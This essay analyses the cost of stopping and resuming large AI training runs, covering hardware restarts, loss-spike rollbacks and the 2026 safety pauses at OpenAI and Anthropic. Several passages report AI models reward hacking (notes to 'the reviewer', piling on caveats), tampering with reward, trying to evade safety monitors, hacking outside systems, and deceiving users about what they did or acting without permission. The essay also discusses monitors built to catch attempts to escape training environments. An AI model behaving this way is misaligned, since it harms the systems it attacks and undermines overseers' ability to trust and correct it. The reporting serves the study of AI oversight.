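*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is the most detailed public study of what is lost when a training run stops, though it covers a cluster much smaller than a frontier one. Lablup, a Korean company that makes software for managing GPU clusters, published the study, which follows the training of Upstage's 102-billion-weight model, Solar Open. The cluster had 63 machines with eight GPUs each, 60 for training and three as spares. Lablup analysed 55 days of measurements and 73 days of operating logs from August to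 December 2025.

For each of 23 abnormal stops, Lablup measured the time since the last burst of writing to storage, which marked the latest checkpoint. The average loss was 0.98 hours, and the total was 22.6 hours, or about 1.7% of 1,294 hours of training. The run saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of the period, so a fault at a random moment should lose about 1.1 hours of work, which is close to the measured average.

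Lablup also reports that operators who stopped a run shortly after a save lost only 0.05 to 0.1 hours (three to six minutes), while unexpected failures late in the interval between saves lost 2 to 3 hours. Lablup cites a 2024 survey of checkpointing for these figures, so they may not be measurements from this cluster, although losses of 2 to 3 hours would fit the cluster's save intervals of 2.2 to 3.3 hours. Operators can time a deliberate pause to follow a save, so its loss should be closer to the three to six minutes.

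Lost training steps were also the smaller part of the delay. Loading the checkpoint and the training data took a median of 31 minutes, several times longer than in the larger clusters above, and read at about a fifth of the storage system's maximum speed. Median downtime was 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where staff restored training by hand and 1.9 hours in the four where automatic retries restored it. Including an average of about one hour of lost work, a typical stop set training back roughly three to four hours.

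Restart attempts often failed. Lablup's software retried automatically about every ten minutes, but only 4 of 12 series of retries restarted training. In one of the other series, the job failed to restart 30 times in a row after training had run well for 25 hours. Only 13 of 104 sessions that staff started by hand reached training. Some failures had nothing to do with the model or the checkpoint. After a hardware repair, for instance, expired GPU licences kept machines out of the pool, and the job could not start without all 60 machines.

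The same cluster had an earlier start-up problem. Reading the data took more than eight hours with 60 machines, although tests on two to four machines had shown nothing wrong. Staff from five organisations traced the problem to the way the machines read from shared storage and cut start-up to under eight minutes.

I would not apply Lablup's downtimes to a frontier developer, which has more spares, better tools and engineers on call at night. But the study shows how much of Meta's smooth record depends on engineering that took years to build. It also shows that a restart can fail for reasons the checkpoint doesn't record.

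### Whether failures limit larger clusters

Larger clusters fail more often, so restarts could in principle take over a run. Epoch AI looked for the size at which faults arrive as fast as the cluster can save a checkpoint. It assumed one failure every 50,000 GPU-hours and, for a model of Llama's size, a save lasting about 2.5 seconds:

50,000 hours ÷ 2.5 seconds ≈ 70 million GPUs

Keeping copies in other GPUs' memory instead of in storage would shorten the save to about 0.32 seconds and raise the limit to about 560 million GPUs. In practice, a developer with that many GPUs would train a larger model, and accounting for this raises the limit to billions or more. Epoch AI also found that spares need not cost much, since a million-GPU cluster would need only about 480 spare machines out of 125,000 even if each repair took a full day.

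This test leaves out the restart. Epoch AI lists recovery time as a cost of failure, but its formula includes only the time spent saving and the work that the run has to repeat. The 2.1% loss for Llama 3.1 405B is an estimate from the same formula, and it assumes a save every four minutes and instant recovery. Adding Epoch AI's figure of five minutes for loading a checkpoint, once every three hours, raises the loss to about 5%. A ten-minute restart raises it to between 7% and 8%, which still fits Meta's "above 90%".

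At 100,000 GPUs the omission matters far more. Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes, of which a full restart takes ten:

effective training time = (18 − 10) / 18 = 44%

Even the 44% figure doesn't include repeated work. Eight minutes is only about 24 steps, so a run that saved every 100 steps would usually fail again before its next save and barely advance. It would have to save much more often to reach 44%.

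The result also depends heavily on the failure rate. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is one per 30,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. At that job's rate, the 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. Hardware tends to fail more in its first months, which may explain part of the difference. Lao and colleagues, using other failure data from Meta, projected losses of about 16% at 64,000 GPUs and 32% at 128,000.

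Salpekar and colleagues' solution was to stop restarting everything. They divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 pause for about three minutes and then continue while it recovers. Over an 18-minute cycle this gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The three-minute pause comes from a single test at full scale, and the 80% is calculated from it. Smaller experiments on 256 GPUs showed no lasting difference in model quality from training with a group missing.

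Epoch AI's conclusion that failures will not limit cluster size therefore looks right, provided developers keep replacing their recovery methods as clusters grow. A deliberate pause needs only one full restart, however large the cluster. A ten-minute restart every 18 minutes would take up much of a run's time, but a single one is a trivial delay in a run of several months.

### Gaps in the published record

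The figures above probably describe good runs by capable teams, because developers mostly write about runs that produced a model. The public would probably never hear of a run that a developer gave up on because it could not be restarted. Results for less successful jobs do sometimes appear. Lao and colleagues cite Meta figures in which effective training time fell to 60% for jobs on 8,192 GPUs, half the size of the Llama 3 cluster.

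Papers that propose new recovery methods have the opposite bias, because a slow conventional restart makes the new method look better. ByteDance's engineers, for example, wrote that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job can take from several hours to days. That may well be true of the hardest faults, but others measured six to ten minutes for a routine restart.

Developers also define their figures differently. Reflection counts only steps that survive into the final model, so repeated work lowers its figure. Google's 93.4% for Gemini 2.5 is the share of time that chips spent computing, which could include steps the run later repeated. Stricter counting may partly explain Beam's low figure. Outsiders can rarely check, since developers tend to publish totals but not logs. Lablup, for instance, withheld its raw data because of confidentiality agreements.

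Nearly all of these restarts also followed faults that engineers were rushing to fix, so the gaps were short. The longest gap Lablup recorded was 53 hours, and gaps at Meta and Google typically lasted minutes. A six-week pause is about 19 times as long as Lablup's longest gap.

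## Loss spikes and rolling back on purpose

After a hardware fault, engineers reload the latest checkpoint because the model itself is fine. Sometimes the model itself goes wrong, and the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage. Engineers then roll back to an older checkpoint and discard the training done since. A rollback is more like a deliberate pause than a hardware restart is, because the machines still work and someone decides to stop.

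### What a loss spike looks like

The usual reason for a rollback in pretraining is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, records hundreds of spikes. The largest of the six models has 375 billion weights and pretrained for 450,000 steps. At step 84,114 its loss was about 0.9, so it typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^−0.9, or 41%. The loss then climbed to 5.4, which corresponds to a probability under 0.5%. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began. The team went back to step 82,001, and the spike did not recur when they repeated the steps.

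A later spike took the loss to about 18. A model that assigned equal probability to all 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 12.4, so the model being trained was briefly worse than random guessing.

Most spikes are far milder. To count them, the team measured how far each step's loss was from the recent norm:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a recent window covering 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance from m in that window. For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 × MAD equals the standard deviation. A spike begins when z passes 5. In the final run, half the spikes during the first of the model's two pretraining phases lasted four steps or fewer.

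### Known causes

Some text is harder on a model than other text. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, describe how Meta trained its OPT-175B model. They left out parts of a public text collection because those parts tended to cause sudden jumps in the size of the gradient in a smaller model. But data alone explains little. The university trained two pairs of models on identical batches in identical order, and the counts within each pair differ widely:

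| Model (billions of weights) | Peak learning rate | Spikes in the final run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 225 | 1 |
| 36 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 403 | 43 |
| 32 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 13 |

A high learning rate makes every update larger, so a bad update does more harm. Six of the university's pretraining stages held the learning rate at its peak, and 43–67% of their spikes occurred in the first 40% of training. For the smallest model, whose learning rate fell steadily, the share was 91%. This fits the idea that a falling rate suppresses later spikes, though the smallest model also differed in other ways.

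Loss can also spike because Adam's v adjusts too slowly when gradients grow. Suppose one weight's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With the common Adam settings given earlier, after 17 steps the average m has risen to 8.5 but √v has reached only 1.63, so each update is 5.2 times its usual size. *COPUS* (2026) attributes spikes that follow a change of batch size to this lag. Both OPT-175B and the university's models used a faster-moving v, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. With those settings the same jump makes updates at most about 11% too large, so lag was probably not the main cause of their spikes.

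Another cause of loss spikes is the network's design. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the model. *Spike No More* (2023) derives an upper limit on the gradient and concludes that the gradient stays small if each layer's addition is small compared with the total. In its experiments, models that met this condition avoided spikes and tolerated higher learning rates.

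Numerical overflow was a serious problem in 2021. OPT-175B used a two-byte number format that cannot hold values above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. Its software multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to keep the gradients in range, and normally cut the factor when they overflowed. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the loss tended to diverge when this factor fell sharply towards zero. Many newer runs, including the university's, use a two-byte format with a much wider range.

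Finally, a faulty chip can silently corrupt the weights, as in the Meta case described earlier. If replaying the same steps on other machines removes the spike, faulty hardware is a likely cause, but if the spike returns at the same step, the cause is probably in the checkpoint or the data.

### Telling a spike that heals from one that does not

Engineers distinguish narrow loss spikes, which fade within a few steps, from wide ones, which persist. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight model Ling, warns that a wide spike can push a model's benchmark scores close to random guessing.

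The same university's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), describes an automatic test that triggers a rollback only if, over the last few steps, the loss exceeded a lower threshold at every step and a higher threshold at least once. The first condition prevents rollbacks for brief jumps, and the second prevents them when the loss is slightly high but stable. For the 375-billion-weight model, when the normal loss was about 0.9, the test required ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. A looser version only sends engineers a message.

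These tests react to spikes because spikes are hard to predict. In *K2-Horizon*, the size of the gradient was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when the spike may already have started.

### Cheap remedies

Waiting is usually enough for narrow spikes and adds no overhead. The next least disruptive remedy is to skip the update, as Ling's developers did when they detected a spike. They mixed the skipped data back into later batches at random. If the spike continued, they automatically lowered the learning rate for the affected step.

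Marin, an open lab that documents its runs in public, skipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent average, a rule it borrowed from the developers of OLMo, an open model. If update sizes followed a bell curve, this would also throw away about one good update in 44. The rule made the spikes in Marin's 32-billion-weight model milder but did not stop them.

### Reloading an older checkpoint

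Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 loss spikes. According to *COPUS*, its developers went back about 100 steps each time and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike, so they lost only about 2,000 steps in total.

Meta's work on OPT-175B was harder, and unusually well documented. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the team's full daily logbook. According to *OPT 175B*, a reference page on the run, the logbook is 114 pages long and training lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022. When the loss diverged, the engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate.

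They also had to choose which checkpoint to restart from. They looked for one where the scaling factor was still at least 1 and after which the final layer's outputs shrank. Both signs can worsen before the loss does, so the latest checkpoint with a normal loss was not always safe to restart from. The reference page lists the run's uptime as only 51.7–58.9%, though that also reflects dozens of hardware restarts.

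The same problem appeared in the university's 375-billion-weight run. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped, and the team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the spike came back. Six of ten attempts got as far as step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within four steps. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. After that, resuming from a new checkpoint at step 199,500 also worked.

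The data for those steps was presumably the same each time, so part of the cause must have been in the state saved at step 199,500. The loss looked normal when the old checkpoint was saved, but the run was already on course for a spike.

More spikes soon followed. The system resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before the team rolled back to step 200,000 and got past the spikes. Each attempt lost only a few dozen steps, but the monitor checks the loss only every 30 minutes. If each attempt had to wait for the next check, the loop would have taken about 20 hours. The team had deliberately set no limit on such loops, because engineers can see from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint is suspect.

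Over the whole run the team made 40 rollbacks of more than 250 steps, 35 of them after a spike. The deepest went back 4,217 steps in the first phase and 3,761 in the second. The rollbacks must therefore have discarded between 17,000 and 164,000 steps in total, equal to 4–36% of the length of the run. The total is probably near the bottom of that range, since few of the other rollbacks are likely to have been as deep as those two.

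### Changing the method and continuing

When a rollback leads to the same spike again, a team can change how it trains and continue from the checkpoint. Meta tried several changes during the OPT-175B run. Tightening the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3 helped. Meta also switched to a simpler optimizer, but learning soon stalled and the engineers switched back.

Marin's run is the best recent example. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that persistent loss spikes appeared around step 70,000. The team had already cut its limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, and it now also limited the size of each update. By step 80,000 these limits could not prevent the spikes. Rebuilding the optimizer state helped for a few thousand steps, and changing the optimizer worked no better.

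The Marin team then changed the network itself by adding QK-Norm. In a language model, each position scores the earlier positions to decide which of them to draw on, and training can become unstable if these scores grow very large. QK-Norm rescales the two quantities that the model compares to compute each score.

According to its working notes, Marin reloaded the weights from step 80,000, kept the optimizer state and raised the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes then disappeared. Marin therefore changed the network's design without discarding the first 80,000 steps of training, about 2.7 trillion tokens.

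For its Kimi K2 model, the Chinese developer Moonshot instead introduced QK-Clip, a rule to curb the same growth in scores, according to *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026). The rule acts when a score exceeds 100.

Some developers now avoid almost all spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one isolated spike in an entire pretraining run and attributes this to close monitoring of the optimizer and the network. Developers therefore get less practice at rollbacks from spikes than they once did.

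### Problems that the loss does not reveal

Undoing a spike discards little training, partly because the spike shows up in the loss within minutes. Other mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer. After fixing its spikes, Marin trained for another 32,000 steps on a new mix of data. The finished model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on a test of school mathematics. The cause was an old copy of one dataset that contained the test's questions in a different format, which made the standard format unfamiliar to the model.

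The training loss had also shifted near step 190,000, which the team traced to a poor data-shuffling method. The team went back to step 160,000 and retrained the 32,000 steps with cleaner data and a better shuffle. The mathematics score rose from 54.7 to 69.1.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a software bug that forced a restart 1 trillion tokens into an 11-trillion-token run. The wording suggests that the team restarted from scratch.

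| Run | Reason for going back | Largest single loss | Share of the finished run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K2-Horizon*, 375 billion weights | Mostly loss spikes | 4,217 steps | 0.9% |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | Software bug | about 1 trillion tokens | 9% |
| Marin, 32 billion weights | Contaminated and badly shuffled data | 32,000 steps | 17% |

### Anthropic's three-day rollback

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes the clearest published case of a deliberate rollback at the frontier, which was unrelated to the loss. In February, the company discarded three days of the RL run for its model Mythos Preview after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn reward without doing the task.

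There were two signs. First, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some of its training tasks did mention a reviewer, but it now wrote these notes even on tasks that didn't. Second, it was exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers.

RL makes this kind of failure easy to produce and hard to notice. If the grader gives higher scores to answers with more caveats, the model learns to add caveats, and its average score goes up. A monitor that flags worsening loss will miss this reward hacking because the score is improving. To catch it, a person or another program has to read what the model writes.

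Anthropic resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the environments, meaning the tasks and graders that the model trains on. This change was essential because the original environments would probably have taught the model the same habits again.

Anthropic had reason to take such habits seriously. In a later experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model attacked computer systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring. It had misbehaved less before this training.

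Rolling back three days undoes everything the model learned in that time, including any useful skills. It also wastes as much machine time as a three-day pause with every chip idle, and delays the run by at least as long. Anthropic did not publish the size of the cluster or the cost.

The case is good evidence that a frontier developer can stop a healthy RL run, roll it back several days and continue. It is much weaker evidence about a long pause because, as far as Anthropic's account shows, the run resumed with the same staff, software and machines.

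### Keeping a clean checkpoint

A rollback only works if a checkpoint from before the problem still exists and loads. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that the newest checkpoint of a 120-billion-weight model was unreadable because of an error during saving, so the developers resumed from one saved 100 steps earlier.

Developers delete most checkpoints as they go. The university saved one about every 250 steps but kept only about one per 5,000 steps long term. A team that noticed a problem late would therefore lose about 2,500 extra steps on average.

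Keeping more checkpoints would cost a tiny fraction of what a frontier run costs. At the storage price given earlier, 90 checkpoints of 12 terabytes, one for each day of a three-month run, would cost about $150,000 a month.

Noticing the problem in time is harder. Anthropic says it did not detect until late in training that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, tended to reward hack. A clean checkpoint might still have existed, but going back to it could have meant repeating much of the run.

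Anthropic has since built automated checks on its environments, but by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

A developer that suspects a problem can pause training while it investigates, or keep training and roll back if the problem is real. Suppose the investigation takes d days and the chance of a real problem is q. Continuing to train wastes q × d days of machine time on average. Pausing wastes (1 − r) × d days, where r is the value of the chips' other work during the pause as a share of what the training would have been worth. With a 20% chance of a real problem, pausing wastes less only if that other work is worth more than 80% as much as the training. Continuing therefore usually wastes less machine time, as long as a clean checkpoint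 is preserved. The case for pausing has to depend on other concerns, such as the danger of letting a misbehaving model keep acting in its training environments.

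## Deliberate pauses in 2026 and how they differ from restarts

The third premise is that a deliberate pause is the same operation as a restart, with a longer gap. There was little public evidence for or against this until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately stopped frontier work several times and described what they had done. Their accounts support a modest version of the premise for RL. OpenAI stopped RL training on its newest models for two weeks, resumed it, and was soon preparing one of them for release. But several of the year's "pauses" did not interrupt a run. Those that did lasted until people judged it safe to continue, whereas a restart ends as soon as the machines work again.

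### Four decisions that go by one name

In a full pause, the developer stops a run and later resumes it from a checkpoint. The third premise is about this case, because the developer has to keep the training state intact and reload it.

A developer that delays the start of a run has no checkpoint to reload and can improve its plans in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates a threefold annual gain from better algorithms. At that rate, the gain over six weeks is a factor of 3^(6/52) ≈ 1.14, so a run that starts six weeks late with up-to-date methods gets about 14% more from the same money, whereas a run that stops halfway mostly keeps the methods it began with.

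A partial pause stops only the work that looks dangerous. This is easy in RL, because a run draws its tasks from many environments and the operators can set the share of any environment to zero. If the suspended environments supplied 10% of the attempts, the share of every other environment rises by about 11% (1/0.9). Training continues without idling the chips, but on a different mix of tasks.

A developer abandons a run or a model when it ends the run or shelves the model with no plan to continue. The checkpoints may stay in storage, but the developer loses what it spent on training unless a later model builds on them.

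Companies have little reason to distinguish deliberate pauses from restarts in public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that the frontier developers have all settled on the milder word "pacing", which could describe either.

### OpenAI's two-week pause and its largest RL run

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI described its response a few weeks later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored code execution in a more restricted form fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

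OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. During that time it hardened its research environments, tested them against attack and extended its monitoring to more of its work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Shepparton News reports that the company did not answer questions about when the pause began. It probably began in late July, since OpenAI announced it on August 18 and later wrote that it followed the Hugging Face incident.

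On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to attack well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to pausing development at that level. OpenAI then paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It moved the paused workloads to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

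The largest RL run OpenAI had planned stayed on hold longer. In the meantime, the company carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence that the model was behaving well and that the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted "the large frontier RL run that was previously paused" on August 28, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

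It isn't clear whether this was a full pause or a delayed start. OpenAI described the run as "planned" in August, which suggests it had not begun, but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, which suggests it was already under way before the hold. "Restarted" could also mean either continuing from a checkpoint or beginning again from the first step. If OpenAI reloaded a checkpoint after weeks on hold, this is the best public example of a full pause on a very large run, but if the run had never begun, the episode provides no evidence about checkpoints.

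The two-week pause is better evidence because it interrupted training already under way. OpenAI confirmed that the work it stopped included some of Astra's own training. By September 1 it judged Astra safe enough to release and called it its most aligned model to date. So two weeks without RL did not ruin the model. OpenAI published nothing about the restart itself, such as how long it took or whether the model's scores dipped afterwards.

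### OpenAI's September stop and a shelved model

OpenAI paused training again within weeks, after further incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reported the pause on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

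OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published three weeks later. By then the company had tightened its security controls and cut frontier-model training off from the internet.

Reporters disagree about when the pause began. Reuters dates the incident behind it to September 2, which would allow a pause of up to 29 days. Other reports give September 20, 11 days before training resumed. Condon puts the decision to pause a few hours after a disclosure on September 25, which would leave only six days. Eleven days seems most likely. Condon may have dated the announcement rather than the pause itself, and Reuters's "September 2" could be "September 20" with a digit missing.

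OpenAI fully paused most of its frontier work during the episode, but it reportedly abandoned the research model involved in the incident instead of resuming it.

OpenAI also set its own test for resuming, and the test was a judgment call. On October 22, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Another company or a regulator could have kept the run stopped for longer after looking at the same systems, though the findings do not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since testers will usually find something.

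While the halt was still in force, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was due in October and was more capable than its predecessor, but that in testing it was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to proceed without the user's permission. It "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a quotation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI turned to making its future models safer instead. It cancelled a release rather than stopping a training run, and nothing prevents it from reusing the saved weights. Even so, of the decisions in this section, this one is the most likely to have wasted a large amount of finished training.

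### Anthropic's freeze and its paused environments

After the February rollback, Anthropic had another interruption in April, when it froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. It wanted to clear its backlog of unvetted environments, and it had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

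During the freeze, Anthropic rebuilt the software that runs the environments, and the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as broken tasks, and restored them only after fixing them. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run. Anthropic did not report stopping any run because of the freeze. The freeze stopped one kind of engineering work, and training could in principle have continued throughout on environments that had passed review.

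In the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and stopped building most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks after its own security incidents came to light in late July and early August. During the pause, it built a program that monitors for attempts to escape a training environment, and adapted it so that RL would not teach the model to evade it. If every attempt that triggered the monitor scored badly, training would favour the attempts it failed to detect.

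Most of Anthropic's RL was running again by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an improved version of the monitor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the episode more broadly, as a pause in the training of unreleased models. Anthropic describes the pause as partial, although its remark that "the majority of RL has resumed" suggests that it extended well beyond a few environments.

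### Anthropic's delayed start

Anthropic next delayed a run that had not begun. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

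The post's title calls this a pause, but no run was in progress, so it offers no evidence about whether a stopped run can continue.

A delayed start is also the hardest of the four to check. A full pause has observable stop and resume dates, but with a delay, outsiders have to take the originally planned start date on trust. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent these weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, a fake delay would probably prompt an employee to speak out. Both points are reasonable. The reply makes an outright fabrication unlikely, but it does little to rule out an overly early estimate of when the run would otherwise have begun.

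| Case | Kind | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Freeze on changes | Changes to production RL environments | Repairs and, apparently, training | About a month | Rebuilt software and reviewed environments |
| OpenAI, July–August | Full pause | RL on the latest models meant for deployment | Research that met the new controls | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
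| OpenAI, until August 28 | Full pause or delayed start | Largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | At least 10 days | New security requirements and evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, summer | Partial pause | Higher-risk RL environments | Other RL | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitor, manual review |
| OpenAI, September | Full pause, with one model reportedly abandoned | RL, evaluation and internal use of frontier models | Unclear | Probably 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
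| OpenAI, September 28 | Abandonment | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | Permanent | None |
| Anthropic, November–January | Delayed start | Pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment work | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on safety |

### Choosing the moment

The third premise is right about the software. Deliberate pauses differ from restarts in how the stop begins, how long it lasts, who decides when it ends and what the run returns to.

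People who plan a pause can save a checkpoint first and avoid the loss of work that a fault causes, but some deliberate stops are nearly as sudden as faults. OpenAI acted immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and it now has a standing rule for stopping at short notice. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, people make the decision to pause, although Nolan describes this step as automatic.

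Under such a rule, deliberate pauses could become frequent and short, much more like restarts. Each stop should lose little training, because an RL run can save every step or two, as Beam did. The time spent clearing false alarms could matter more. A run with one false alarm a day, each taking two hours to clear, would lose about 8% of its time. OpenAI has not published how often its alerts stop a run.

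### The length of the gap

A two-week pause is about 2,000 times as long as a ten-minute restart, and more than two and a half times as long as the most time Llama 3.1 405B could have lost to its 466 stops combined. Past restarts therefore provide little evidence about what such a pause costs.

A long enough gap can also make it unwise to resume at all. Suppose that a developer stops a run after spending a fraction f of its budget C and waits g years. Finishing the run costs (1 − f) × C. At the same threefold annual gain, a fresh run of the same quality costs C / 3^g. Starting again is cheaper when

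1 / 3^g < 1 − f, so g > −ln(1 − f) / ln 3

As training methods become more efficient, starting over eventually takes no more compute than finishing a paused run. That point comes after about seven and a half months if the run was half done, 11 weeks if it was 20% done, and five weeks if it was 10% done. A six-week pause near the beginning of a run could therefore lead a developer to abandon it and start again, even if the old checkpoint loads perfectly.

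This calculation is rough. It counts only the cost of training, not the time a fresh run would take, and a developer can adopt some improvements midway, as Marin did when it added QK-Norm. Both favour resuming. But methods may now be improving faster than Epoch AI's estimate allows, which would favour restarting. ABC News reports METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If algorithmic gains had sped up by the same factor, the break-even times would halve.

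### Deciding that it is over

A restart ends when the hardware works again, which software can usually check automatically. None of the 2026 pauses could end that way. Some depended on repairs, such as moving workloads to isolated systems, and others on evidence, such as tests of whether a model was behaving well. Repairs can be scheduled, although engineers often underestimate how long they will take. If a test of the model's behaviour fails, nobody knows how much longer the pause will last, because the developer may have to change the training method and test again, or give up on the model.

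The work also resumed unevenly. OpenAI restored some code execution soon after the July incident, resumed its main RL after two weeks, restarted its largest run on August 28, and still had experiments on hold in September. Anthropic's higher-risk environments followed the same pattern. Any single figure for the length of these pauses therefore covers only the work that resumed easily.

A pause with no end date is harder to plan around, because a manager who knows that a cluster will be free for exactly two weeks can give it a two-week job. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, raised a related concern, telling Nolan he wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the frontier companies instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Deciding in advance what conditions must be met before resuming, as Anthropic did for its reassigned teams in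 April, would address part of that concern, but it would not set an end date.

### What the run returns to

After a hardware fault, engineers try to restore the run exactly as it was, whereas after a deliberate pause they have usually changed something on purpose. OpenAI resumed RL with stronger isolation and wider monitoring, and from October its frontier training had no internet access. It also began to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL. Anthropic resumed with a new monitor and without some of its environments.

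Some of these changes keep using compute after the pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it watches, though this varies widely between workloads. If generating attempts takes 80% of an RL run's resources, as it did for Beam, monitoring would add 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% to the compute the run needs. On a cluster of fixed size, a 90-day run would then take about two weeks longer, as much time as the pause itself. A company could add the same monitoring without pausing, so this extra time is not strictly an effect of the pause. But an outsider comparing the run's finish date with the original plan would see the two delays added together.

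### What the companies said about cost

Neither company has published a figure for what any of these stops cost. OpenAI has been the clearest, saying that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That covers the engineering work as well as the interruption, so the cost of the two-week RL pause can't be separated out, and it isn't clear whether the chips were even idle. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", but he was describing lost ground in a close race with other developers and gave no estimate of wasted compute or salaries.

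Both companies also have reasons to stress the sacrifice. A costly pause is better evidence of good intentions than a cheap one, and Amodei was using his announcement to argue for slowing down the whole industry. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the six-week delay was cheap, but it does make it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a serious loss.

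### No public case of a long pause in pretraining

No developer has publicly described stopping a pretraining run midway for weeks and then resuming it. Anthropic's delay came before its run began. OpenAI specified RL when it described its August pause, and Reuters lists only RL and internal use of the models as resuming on October 1. Condon's phrase "training of its latest artificial intelligence models" could also cover pretraining, but no later report confirms this.

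This pattern makes sense because the model runs programs and uses tools only in RL, so that is where a misbehaving model can do damage before release. A developer worried about what a model might do in training will therefore stop RL first. The greater concern with pretraining is that somebody might steal the valuable weights it produces. A developer can address that by improving its security before the run begins, as Anthropic is doing now.

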